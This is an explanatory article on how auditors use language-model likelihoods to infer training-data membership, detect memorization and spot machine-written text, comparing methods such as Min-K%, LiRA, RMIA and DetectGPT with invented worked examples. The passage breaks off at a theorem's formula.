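# Telling memorized text from newly generated text in audits of language models and training data

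## What is being told apart, and what does a likelihood measure?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of documents, the training data, by adjusting billions of internal numbers, the weights, until the model gives high probability to the words that come next in those documents. To write, the trained model computes a probability for every possible next word, selects one according to a rule, adds it to the text, and repeats.

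Developers of commercial models rarely disclose what they trained on. Authors and publishers want to learn whether a company used their work, and researchers who publish tests for AI systems worry that the answers leaked into training. People who assemble new training collections may want to keep out machine-written text. All of these groups have used the probability that a model gives to a piece of text to investigate. But a model gives high probability both to text from its training data and to text it has just composed that appears nowhere in that data.

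### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) give the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". To score an existing passage, an auditor feeds it to the model and records the probability the model assigns to each token, based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole passage.

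Such products shrink fast. In a 50-token passage where every single token has a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, point out. Researchers therefore add up logarithms, and they divide by length so that long and short passages become comparable. For a passage x of L tokens:

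- log-likelihood(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_L | x₁ … x_{L−1})
- loss(x) = −log-likelihood(x) / L
- perplexity(x) = e^loss(x), with natural logarithms

Perplexity is the easiest of the three to interpret. A perplexity of 7 means that each token in the passage was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from seven equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty.

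Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are before the next token arrives. It is the sum of −p log p over all candidate tokens. If a model gives 97% to one token and 3% to another, the entropy is low, about 0.13. If the 3% token then turns up, the entropy is still 0.13, but the loss on that token is 3.5. A high loss therefore means something different where the entropy is low than where it is high.

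Developers typically train a language model by minimizing its loss, the negative log-likelihood of the training texts, so a low loss on a passage hints that the passage was among them. The hint is weak because training also lowers the loss on similar text, including much that nobody had written yet.

### Three questions

Audits of this kind tend to conflate three questions: whether a text was in the training data, whether a model's output is a copy of training text, and whether a machine wrote a given text.

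The answers to these questions can differ for the same text. A novel can be in the training data without ever appearing in a model's output. A chatbot's reply can be machine-generated without copying anything. When a chatbot repeats a newspaper article word for word, the output comes from a machine, but a journalist wrote the text. A machine-written web page can become training data for a later model.

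Work on the first question is usually called membership inference. It tries to decide from a model's behaviour whether a text was a member, that is, part of its training data. The literature calls these methods "attacks", a term from privacy research, even when the person using them is an author checking for her own book. A copy that differs by a comma gives the model the same content, so *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) counts a passage as a non-member only if the training data contains neither the passage nor a near-duplicate of it.

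The standard vocabulary for the second question comes from an essay for lawyers, *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024). Under its definitions, a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Reconstruction covers any means of getting the copy out, including some that involve no prompting. Regurgitation is narrower: the model generates a near-exact copy in its output, whether or not the user wanted one. Extraction is narrower still, because the user deliberately prompts the model to get the copy. Memorization is a property the model acquires in training, and regurgitation is one sign of it.

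Lemley and Cooper use "regurgitation" only for unintended copies. The wider sense, which includes intended copies, suits an audit better because a copied page is equally good evidence whatever the user intended. None of these terms settles a legal case. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that proof of memorization, a technical matter, should be kept distinct from proof of copying under copyright law.

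### Most members are never memorized

A model can only memorize what was in its training data, so a valid extraction also proves membership. But membership is far from enough to show that the model memorized the text.

The cleanest evidence comes from OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training corpus is public. Cooper and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the corpus and had it continue by always choosing the most probable next token. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.74% of the passages. For 5,000 comparable passages written after the training cutoff, the rate was 0.04%, all from a single passage that turned out to be contaminated. With continuations of only ten tokens, the rates were 7.54% and 1.84%, because a capable model can sometimes predict ten tokens correctly without having memorized them.

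The 0.74% figure is a lower bound because it counts only exact continuations under one way of prompting. When the same researchers scored the probability of each 50-token continuation, the share showing memorization rose to 2.64%, with a false alarm rate of about one in a thousand. The great majority of members still showed no detectable verbatim trace. Other estimates range from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences, and Lemley and Cooper warn that each depends heavily on the model, data and extraction method.

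Individual books show the same unevenness. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce almost all of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* was also in its training data, but when Lemley and Cooper supplied the opening sentences, the model continued with a different story. The continuation did name the book's characters, whom the prompt had not mentioned, so the model had retained something from the book, though not its text.

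A membership test can detect training texts that a model is very unlikely to reproduce, so it can pick up different things from a test that looks for copies. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran one of the strongest known membership tests on a small model they had trained. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest, 713 were members. Even the most extractable of those 713 would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of appearing once.

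### Four invented passages

The example below shows how this affects a likelihood score. Its four passages and their probabilities are invented. Each passage continues a longer text, and each word counts as one token.

| Invented passage | What it is | Token probabilities | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lanterns guard sleeping harbours" | A memorized slogan, repeated on thousands of training pages | 0.95, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
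| "The meeting went well" | Newly generated by the model, copied from nowhere | 0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| "His ferry left early" | An ordinary member, in the training data once | 0.42, 0.03, 0.5, 0.12 | 1.80 | 6.0 |
| "Her kettle sang flat" | A human text that was never in the training data | 0.4, 0.02, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.96 | 7.1 |

The probabilities in the first row multiply to 0.894, so the loss is −ln(0.894)/4, or about 0.03, and the perplexity is e^0.03. The other rows are calculated the same way.

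Suppose an auditor labels every sentence below some perplexity a member of the training data. A cut-off of 3 catches the slogan but misses the ferry sentence and wrongly flags the sentence the model generated. Raising the cut-off to 6.5 catches the ferry sentence but still flags the generated one. No cut-off separates the two members from the two non-members, because the generated sentence has a lower perplexity than the ferry sentence. Training on the ferry sentence did raise its probability a little, to almost twice that of the kettle sentence. But the generated sentence is about 95 times as probable as the ferry sentence, for reasons unrelated to membership.

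Low perplexity is also a poor sign of machine authorship in this example, because the slogan has lower perplexity than the only line that a machine composed.

Real outputs behave similarly. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, had the open model Pythia continue Wikipedia quotations and collected the stretches in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9. They cut these into six-token windows and searched for each one in the training corpus. Only 41% of the 4,701 windows occurred there. Differences in tokenization may have hidden some matches, but a large share of the model's high-probability text was apparently not verbatim training text. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in both human and machine writing, short snippets that match a large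 reference corpus have lower perplexity on average than snippets that do not. That average difference does not tell an auditor whether a particular passage was memorized.

### Why a good average is not enough

Every membership test computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Two rates describe how well a given threshold works. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. A looser threshold raises both. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

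Papers most often report AUC as their main result, but it can mislead. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical tests. One identifies 0.1% of people in a dataset with certainty and guesses about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. They have the same average accuracy, but only the first can support a claim about a particular person, even though its AUC is barely above one half.

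The same researchers then tried the plain loss test on an image classifier, with equal numbers of members and non-members. It was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test ranked as most likely to be members, it was right 48% of the time, worse than chance. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. It did reliably identify images that had not been in training, by their high loss.

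The ranking of tests can also change with the metric. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) compared tests that judge whole datasets. The paper's own method had a slightly lower AUC than its closest rival (0.952 against 0.961), but it found more of the training datasets at a false positive rate of 5% (89% against 70%).

An auditor mostly makes accusations, and a false accusation does more harm than a missed one. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) reports finding 42% of members, the texts that were in the training data, at a false positive rate of 5%, averaged over three commercial models. Suppose a publisher applies a test with those rates to 1,000 articles, 100 of which were in the training data. It would flag 42 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so more than half of the accusations would be wrong. Carlini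 and colleagues recommend reporting results at false positive rates of 0.1% or lower for this reason, but much work on language models reports them at 5%.

### Who audits, and with what access

What an auditor can measure depends on their access to the system. Most outsiders, including ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude, can only send a prompt and read the reply, since commercial interfaces now expose little or no probability information. They can only estimate a likelihood, for instance by asking for the next word many times and counting how often each answer appears. The literature usually calls this black-box access, and it calls access to token probabilities gray-box. However, *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "black-box" to include token probabilities, so a method said to work on black-box models may still need them. Anyone who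 holds the weights, as with Llama, can compute every probability exactly and sample without limit. Access to the training corpus is different in kind, because it lets an auditor search for the text directly.

Rights holders usually have the least access, although they have the most at stake. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) considers an owner who can only query a model that someone has trained further on a specialised collection. Training text sometimes reappears word for word, but such cases are hard to elicit, and a test based on them has no controlled error rate.

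Benchmark makers, who publish the test questions used to compare models, often have just as little access. Their one advantage is that they care about a whole dataset, so they can combine many weak hints, while a novelist with one book has few.

Model developers have both the weights and the training corpus, so they can search the corpus to check whether it contains a given text or whether an output copies from it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a tool that finds every stretch of an output that appears verbatim in the corpus and cannot be extended without breaking the match. It keeps only the rarest of these, so that stock phrases do not count as copies. Developers still run membership tests, mainly to measure how much a model would reveal about its training data to others.

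Corpus builders have documents but no particular model under suspicion. They want to know whether a person or a machine wrote each page, and they can use any open-weight model to measure how predictable the text is. But if that model has memorized a human-written page from its own training data, the page will look at least as predictable as machine-written text.

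## How do membership inference methods turn likelihoods into scores?

In the invented example, any loss cut-off that flagged the ferry sentence, a member of the training data, would also flag the sentence the model had just written. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to know what the ferry sentence's loss would have been if the model had never seen it. The auditor can't measure that on the finished model, because its developer trained it once, on one collection of text. Most membership inference methods are attempts to estimate that loss.

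In the formulas below, x is the text being tested, and p(x) is the probability that the target model (the model being audited) assigns to all of x.

### Loss alone

The simplest method uses the loss as it stands:

- call x a member if loss(x) < cut-off

Comparing a text's loss with a fixed cut-off takes one pass through the model and needs only the probability of each token. Carlini and colleagues showed the weakness of this method by training 1,024 image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, so that each image was in the training data of some models and missing from others. The images differed in how high their loss was when a model had not seen them, and in how far training lowered it. Some unusual images were easy to learn, and some ordinary ones stayed hard. Using a single cut-off for all images confuses these differences with signs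 of membership.

For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), researchers generated 200,000 samples from GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, and sorted them by perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text a high likelihood. Among the samples with the lowest perplexity was the complete MIT licence, a software licence that GPT-2 had memorized after seeing it thousands of times. But the low-perplexity samples also included many false positives, such as repetitive text, which language models often give a high likelihood even when they have not memorized it.

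### A second predictor for comparison

One remedy is to ask how predictable the text is to something other than the target model. If that something is a second language model, the reference model, the score is a ratio:

- reference ratio(x) = p(x) / p_ref(x)

When the target and reference models both assign a text a high likelihood, the ratio stays near 1. If the target assigns it a much higher likelihood than the reference does, one possible explanation is that the target was trained on it. *Ethicist* (2023) notes that the reference can be a much smaller model trained on the same data or a model trained on different data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) used Meta's LLaMA-7B as the reference for LLaMA-65B, which has about nine times as many weights. The smaller model should predict ordinary English nearly as well while memorizing less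 of its training data.

The auditor needs token probabilities from the target model and a suitable reference model, and it is hard to check whether a reference model is suitable. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, point out that the reference model may also have memorized the text. The ratio of the two models' likelihoods is then about 1, and the test misses a true member.

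A cheaper comparison uses zlib, an ordinary file-compression program that shortens text by exploiting repeated strings and frequent characters:

- zlib score(x) = −log p(x) / compressed size of x

With logarithms to base 2, the numerator is the number of bits that an ideal compressor built on the language model would need to store the text. The score therefore compares two compressors, and a low value suggests membership. A page that repeats one line fifty times has a tiny numerator, but zlib also shrinks it to almost nothing, so the ratio does not drop. The correction is crude because zlib does not model grammar or meaning. It compresses a fluent, unremarkable sentence about as badly as an odd one, so its output does not show that the fluent sentence was easy to predict without memorization.

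### The same model on changed text or in a changed context

An auditor without a second model can use the target as its own yardstick. The neighbourhood comparison, which *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) introduced, creates slightly altered versions of the text and measures their loss too:

- neighbourhood score(x) = average loss of the altered versions − loss(x)

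A masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks, generates the alterations, as *Gap-K%* (2026) describes. For the ferry sentence it might propose "His boat left early" or "His ferry sailed early". These variants are about as natural as the original, so a model that never saw any of them should assign them all similar likelihoods. If the exact wording "His ferry left early" has a noticeably higher likelihood than the variants, training may have raised it. The auditor needs the target's loss on each variant and a public masked model, but does not need to know the training data. The neighbourhood paper reports that the method beat reference-model attacks when the attacker had only realistic data for training the reference model.

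The weak point of the neighbour-based score is the quality of the neighbours. Wu and Cao (2025) note in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* that it is hard to alter every text by the same amount. A clumsy substitution raises the loss because it reads badly, and the original then looks like a member only because it is better written. Shi and colleagues observe that the score is identical to that of DetectGPT, a detector of machine-written text.

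ReCaLL leaves the text alone and changes what comes before it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReCall*, place a prefix P in front of the text, made of passages that the model certainly did not train on, and measure the loss again:

- ReCaLL(x) = loss(x after P) / loss(x)

Xie and colleagues found that such a prefix raises the loss of members more than that of non-members, so a high ratio suggests membership. Suppose the prefix raises the loss of the ferry sentence from 1.80 to 2.20 and that of the kettle sentence, a non-member, from 1.96 to 2.05. The ratios are 1.22 and 1.05. Drawing on earlier work on how models use their context, they suggest that reading examples in a prompt acts somewhat like a brief round of further training. Unfamiliar text in the prompt would then shift the model's predictions, disturbing passages it has learned more than passages it hasn't.

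An auditor can easily get known non-members by writing new text or taking pages published after the model's training ended. Xie and colleagues use the same prefix for every text they test. They got worse results when they chose a separate prefix for each text, probably because each prefix puts the scores on a slightly different scale.

### The least likely tokens

Most words in a passage are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it, and they dilute the average. Shi and colleagues start from the idea that unseen text tends to contain a few words that surprise the model badly, while seen text has fewer of them. Min-K% therefore ignores everything but the worst-predicted tokens:

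- Min-K%(x) = average of log p(token | preceding tokens), over the k% of tokens with the lowest probability

Min-K% scores are negative, and a score closer to zero suggests membership. Shi and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to 50 and settled on 20, so a 100-token passage gets its score from 20 tokens. The method needs only the probability of each token in the text, but it doesn't adjust for how predictable the text would be to a model that hadn't seen it. As a result, *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports, Min-K% tends to classify unseen text as a member when the text consists of common words.

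Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, add the allowance token by token. At each position the model has a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these tell the auditor how surprising the next token was likely to be. Let μ be the average log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions, which is simply the negative of the entropy, and let σ be the standard deviation around that average:

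- token score = (log p(token | preceding tokens) − μ) / σ
- Min-K%++(x) = average of the lowest k% of token scores

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two positions, in a vocabulary of ten tokens, where the actual next token has a probability of 0.2. Min-K% treats the two alike. At the first position, the other nine tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally, so the actual token is the most probable, and its Min-K%++ score is +2.0. At the second, one other token has a probability of 0.72 and the remaining eight have 0.01 each, so the actual token scores −0.57. Zhang and colleagues argue that training tends to make the actual next token a local peak, as at the first position, even in difficult text where its absolute probability stays low.

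The mean and standard deviation take no extra computation, but they require the model's probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position, which closed commercial models do not provide.

### The four invented passages, scored

Computing a reference ratio for the four passages requires a second model, so the table uses an invented one that was not trained on the slogan or the ferry sentence. Each passage has only four words, so Min-K% uses the least likely word.

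| Passage | Member? | Loss | Min-K% | Reference model's token probabilities | Reference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lanterns guard sleeping harbours" | Yes | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.002, 0.05, 0.05, 0.2 | 894,000 |
| "The meeting went well" | No | 0.66 | −1.20 | 0.55, 0.25, 0.8, 0.5 | 1.3 |
| "His ferry left early" | Yes | 1.80 | −3.51 | 0.4, 0.015, 0.5, 0.1 | 2.5 |
| "Her kettle sang flat" | No | 1.96 | −3.91 | 0.4, 0.021, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.95 |

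For the ferry sentence, the target's probabilities multiply to 0.000756 and the reference model's to 0.0003, which gives the ratio of 2.5.

To catch the ferry sentence with each method, an auditor might set the cut-offs at a loss below 1.9, a Min-K% score above −3.7 and a reference ratio above 2. As before, the loss then flags the generated meeting sentence along with the two members (the slogan and the ferry sentence). Min-K% flags all three too, because it uses only the least likely word in each, and the meeting sentence has no very unlikely word. The reference ratio correctly flags only the two members.

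That success depends on the reference model. If the reference had also trained on the pages that carry the slogan, it might have given the slogan a probability of 0.9. The ratio would then be 0.99, and the test would miss the most thoroughly memorized of the four texts. If the reference had been a weaker model that gave the meeting sentence a probability of only 0.025 instead of 0.055, that sentence would have a ratio of 2.9 and rank above the ferry sentence. The ratio rises whenever the target predicts a text better than the reference does, even if the target is just a better model and has not memorized the text.

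*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) combines these ideas in a score for fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further on a smaller, specialised collection. It selects a text's least likely tokens and computes the share to which the target gives a higher probability than the reference does. Using the two least likely words of each invented sentence, the ferry sentence scores 1, the meeting sentence one half and the kettle sentence 0. Counting tokens keeps one very large gap in probability from dominating the score, but it ignores how large the gaps are.

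### LiRA: training models with and without the text

All the scores so far infer how the model would have treated the text unseen. The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, measures it on other models. Carlini and colleagues treat membership as a choice between two hypotheses: either the target comes from the population of models that trained on x, or it comes from the population that did not. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test at any fixed false positive rate compares how probable the observed model is under each hypothesis. Nobody can compute that for a whole model, so LiRA replaces the model with one number, its loss on x. The procedure is:

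1. Draw many random training sets from data like the target's, arranged so that x is in half of them, and train one reference model on each.
2. Record the loss on x under every reference model. The models that trained on x form the IN group, the others the OUT group.
3. Fit a normal distribution, the bell curve, to each group, which means estimating the means μ_in and μ_out and the standard deviations σ_in and σ_out.
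4. Measure the target model's loss on x and compute the ratio.

- LiRA(x) = density of loss(x) under the IN curve / density of loss(x) under the OUT curve

Suppose the OUT models have an average loss of 1.95 on the ferry sentence, the IN models average 1.80, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.08. The target model's loss of 1.80 is then 5.8 times as probable under the IN curve as under the OUT curve. For the meeting sentence, suppose the OUT models average 0.65 and the IN models 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for both. The target's loss of 0.66 gives a ratio of about 0.5, which suggests that the sentence is a non-member. The target's loss is far lower on this sentence than on the ferry sentence, but the OUT models, which were not trained on it, have about the same loss.

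Assuming that scores follow bell curves reduces the number of reference models needed. With only four numbers to estimate per text, Carlini and colleagues matched an earlier method that assumed no particular shape while using 400 times fewer models. For image classifiers, they first transformed the model's confidence because raw losses do not follow a bell curve. Hayes and colleagues found that the plain loss worked better for language models. The same reference models can also be used for every text in the pool, since each text is in about half of the training sets.

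Even so, the method takes a great deal of computation. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models, the largest with about a billion weights. They used 128 reference models per attack because doubling the number to 256 barely improved the result. An outsider would need the target's architecture, a good idea of its training recipe and data, and the means to repeat the training dozens of times. For a large commercial model, only the developer comes close to having all of these.

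A variant called offline takes less compute because it trains only OUT models, before the auditor knows which texts to test. The score is the estimated probability that a model that had not seen x would do worse on it. In the ferry example, an OUT model would reach a loss of 1.80 or lower about 3% of the time, so the score is 0.97. Without IN models, the auditor can't estimate what the loss on x would be if x had been in the training data. The method therefore scores a text the same way whether training on it would change its loss slightly or greatly.

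### RMIA: fewer models, more comparison texts

LiRA's appetite for models comes mainly from the standard deviations. With one IN model and one OUT model there is no spread to measure, and with four of each the estimate is poor. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, avoid estimating any spread. Their method, RMIA (robust membership inference attack), needs only an average over the reference models, which even one or two can supply roughly. To judge whether a given advantage over that average is large, it compares x with many other texts z from the same general population:

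- α(x) = p(x) / average of p_ref(x) over the reference models
- RMIA(x) = share of comparison texts z for which α(x) / α(z) ≥ γ

The threshold γ is 1 or slightly more. With γ = 1 and 10,000 comparison texts that the target did not train on, a score of 0.99 means that x gained at least as much over the reference average as 9,900 of those texts did. Zarifzadeh and colleagues show that a cut-off of 0.99 then gives an expected false positive rate of 1%. Computing α for another text takes a few passes through existing models, which is far less computation than training another model. RMIA scores more texts instead of training more models, as LiRA does to learn how much the score varies.

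The average should in principle include models that trained on x. The offline version uses only models that did not, and scales their average up because training on a text usually raises its probability.

For a single target model and a fixed set of comparison texts, the RMIA score never decreases as α(x) increases, so it ranks texts in the same order as α(x), apart from ties. α(x) is a reference ratio with the reference averaged over several models. The auditor uses the comparison texts to set the cut-off. This fits the finding by Hayes and colleagues that RMIA separated members from non-members about equally well with and without comparison texts. They also found that the set must be large. With 10,000 comparison texts, the score moves in steps of 0.0001, so the auditor cannot set a false positive rate finer than that.

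The evidence on how few reference models suffice is mixed. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that RMIA clearly outperforms LiRA with one or two reference models on image and tabular data. With language models, Hayes and colleagues found that RMIA did better with 4 to 16 reference models, but LiRA did better with one or two and with more than 16. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, object that the RMIA code in that comparison differs from the published method. In their own runs, RMIA was better with few models and the two were statistically indistinguishable with many. Shokri co-designed RMIA, so a comparison by a third group would be stronger evidence than either result.

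### Scores for single tokens

Tao and Shokri also replace RMIA's count of comparison texts with a continuous quantity, so that the score no longer moves in steps. Their method, InfoRMIA, can run on each token separately. At every position, the comparison set consists of the other tokens in the vocabulary, which removes the need to collect comparison texts:

- token score = log( p(token) / p_avg(token) ) + KL(p_avg ‖ p)

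All probabilities are conditional on the preceding tokens, and p_avg is the average over the reference models. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the target model's probabilities for all possible next tokens differ from the reference average, and is zero when they are identical. Averaging the token scores gives a score for the passage, but Tao and Shokri present this as a proof of concept and expect that better ways to combine the scores exist.

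For the ferry sentence, the first term is 0.05 for "His", 0.69 for "ferry", 0 for "left" and 0.18 for "early", so "ferry" accounts for three quarters of the target model's advantage over the reference model. A passage in an audit can therefore score high mainly because it contains a famous name or a stock phrase. Tao and Shokri examined the two highest-scoring passages in a test on text that contained private details. The model had mostly memorized the words around the phone numbers and identifiers, not the identifiers themselves. Computing the token scores requires the complete next-token probabilities of the target and reference models, so auditors can't compute them for closed systems.

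### Scores from outputs alone

Someone who can only send prompts and read replies has no loss to start from. The n-gram coverage attack of Hallinan and colleagues has the model attempt the text instead. The auditor gives it the opening of the passage, usually with an instruction to continue it as written, and collects many different continuations. Each one gets a similarity score against the real continuation:

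- coverage(x) = share of the tokens in the real continuation that fall inside a run of at least L tokens that also appears in the model's output

Suppose the real text continues "early because the fog had lifted over the bay", and the model writes "late because the fog had closed the bay". With L = 3, the run "because the fog had" covers four of the nine words in the real text, for a score of 0.44. With L = 2, "the bay" also counts, and the score is 0.67. A larger L keeps common word pairs from counting as evidence.

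The auditor then takes the best score among all the continuations. Generating more continuations tends to improve the result. Hallinan and colleagues reason that a model will rarely reproduce an unseen text closely by accident, so one close match is more informative than many misses. This reasoning is most reliable for long, unusual passages, because a standard contract clause or a much-quoted proverb can produce a close match even if the particular document was not in the training data.

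Another approach rebuilds the likelihood itself. Niu and colleagues do this by sampling the next word repeatedly at each position. With ten samples per word, a word with a probability of 3% will usually not turn up at all. To avoid estimates of zero, they give partial credit for words of similar meaning, so "boat" counts for something where the text has "ferry". They average the logarithms into an estimated loss and repeat the procedure after a prefix of known non-members and after a prefix of texts known to be in the training data:

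- score(x) = (loss after non-member prefix − loss after member prefix) / loss without prefix

This method uses ReCaLL's idea with a second prefix added. Because it gives partial credit, its estimate mixes memorization of the wording with the ability to capture the meaning, which a capable model can do for text it has never seen. The method also takes many requests to the model, for example 960 for a 32-word passage with ten samples per word and three contexts.

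Niu and colleagues also compare their score with one that divides word by word before averaging. When the model is almost certain of a word, the word's log probability is close to zero, and dividing by it produces extreme values. They therefore sum over the words first and divide once.

### What takes the place of a model that never saw the text

*Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2026) sorts many of these methods by how they approximate the general predictability of a text. Some use an outside source, such as a second model or zlib, and others sample variations of the text and score them with the target model. The paper leaves out Min-K% because it is a single quantity with nothing to compare it to. Plain loss also lacks a comparison, so using it in effect assumes that every text would be equally predictable to a model that had not trained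 on it. LiRA comes closest to observing that predictability directly, because its OUT models are trained without the text.

| Source of the estimate | Methods | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| None: one cut-off for all texts | Plain loss, Min-K% | Probability of each token in the text |
| Several models, some or all trained without the text | LiRA, RMIA, InfoRMIA | Token probabilities, similar training data and the means to train models; for InfoRMIA's token scores, all next-token probabilities |
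| One other model | Reference ratio | Token probabilities and a suitable second model |
| A compression program | zlib score | Probability of the whole text |
| The target on reworded text | Neighbourhood comparison | Loss on each version and a masked language model |
| The target after a prefix | ReCaLL; the sampling method of Niu and colleagues | Known non-members, with token probabilities for ReCaLL, or known members and many replies for the sampling method |
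| The target's other candidates for the next token | Min-K%++ | Probability of every token in the vocabulary |
| None: assumes close reproduction of unseen text is rare | N-gram coverage | Many replies to one prompt |

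## Why do training text and newly generated text get similar scores?

In the invented example, the sentence the model had just written had a loss of 0.66, far below the 1.80 of the ferry sentence, which was in the training data. Real models often give their own text a lower loss than training text, because the loss is calculated from the same probabilities the model uses to choose its words.

### How the choice of words lowers the loss

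At each step a model gives every token a probability, and a decoding rule picks a token. Plain sampling draws a token at random according to those probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities reach a set total, such as 0.9. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likelier tokens before the draw.

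Suppose a vocabulary has five words, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04. The average loss on the next word then depends on where the word comes from:

| Source of the word | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.51 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Top-k sampling with k = 2 | 0.79 |
| Plain sampling | 1.16 |
| A person who uses the five words with frequencies 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.41 |

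Under plain sampling, the average loss equals the entropy, since a word with probability p appears with frequency p and has a loss of −log p. The other three rules push the loss below the entropy. The person's loss is higher because people use some words more often than the model predicts. A person who kept to the model's most probable words would have a lower loss, but *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) reports that human text generally has a higher perplexity than machine text.

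Generated text should therefore be easier to detect when the decoding rule cuts off more of the unlikely words. *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2021) reports that top-k output was easier to detect than nucleus output, which is consistent with top-k output being less diverse.

Training lowers the loss on a human text too, but usually by much less. In the invented LiRA calculation, training on the ferry sentence lowered its loss from 1.95 to 1.80. In the five-word example, greedy decoding lowers the loss on a single word by 0.65 compared with plain sampling.

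An auditor usually sees a generated text without its prompt, which can raise the loss again. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, then scored the reply without the request, using the open model Falcon. The perplexity score was 2.20, above the average for both human and machine text, because without the request Falcon gives a low probability to "capybara" and "astrophysicist" appearing together. Like membership tests, machine-text detectors therefore need to allow for how surprising a text would be anyway.

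### Detectors with nearly the same formulas

Three well-known detectors make the allowance as follows, with p standing for the probabilities of the scoring model:

- DetectGPT(x) = log p(x) − average of log p over reworded versions of x
- Fast-DetectGPT(x) = (log p(x) − expected log p of alternative tokens) / standard deviation of that log p
- Binoculars(x) = loss of x under model A / average loss under model A of the tokens that model B predicts

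A high score on DetectGPT or Fast-DetectGPT suggests a machine author, while a low score does so on Binoculars.

DetectGPT and the neighbourhood comparison are the same method. They gave identical results when Koike and colleagues ran both with the same masked model and the same share of words replaced. Only the reasoning differs. A membership auditor expects the exact wording to stand out from its neighbours because the model trained on it, while a detector's user expects this because the model wrote it.

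Fast-DetectGPT skips the rewording. At each position it takes the alternatives from a model's own list of next-token probabilities, so it can calculate the average and the spread directly. If the scoring model also supplies the alternatives, the average at each position is the μ of Min-K%++ and the spread is its σ:

- Fast-DetectGPT(x) = sum of (log p(token | preceding tokens) − μ) / √(sum of σ²)

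Min-K%++ divides each token's difference by that token's own σ and averages only the lowest k% of the results. If σ were the same at every position and k were 100, the Fast-DetectGPT score would equal the Min-K%++ score times the square root of the text's length, so the two would rank texts of equal length in the same order.

Binoculars divides instead of subtracting as Min-K%++ does. It uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and a version of it tuned to follow instructions, and labels a text as machine-written if it scores below 0.901. If the two models were the same, the denominator would be the entropy and the score would be loss divided by entropy. In the five-word example, greedy decoding would then score 0.44, plain sampling 1 and the human writer 1.22. The capybara paragraph scored 0.73 because Falcon's predictions for such an odd text were also uncertain, which raised the denominator.

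### One best score for both tasks

Koike and colleagues, in work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, prove that this resemblance has a mathematical basis. Let P_M(x) be the probability that model M gives to text x, and let P_Q(x) be its probability in an idealized distribution Q of human writing. Their theorem says that one ratio is the best score for both membership inference and machine-text detection, at any fixed false positive rate:

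- Λ(x) = P_M(x) / P_Q(x)

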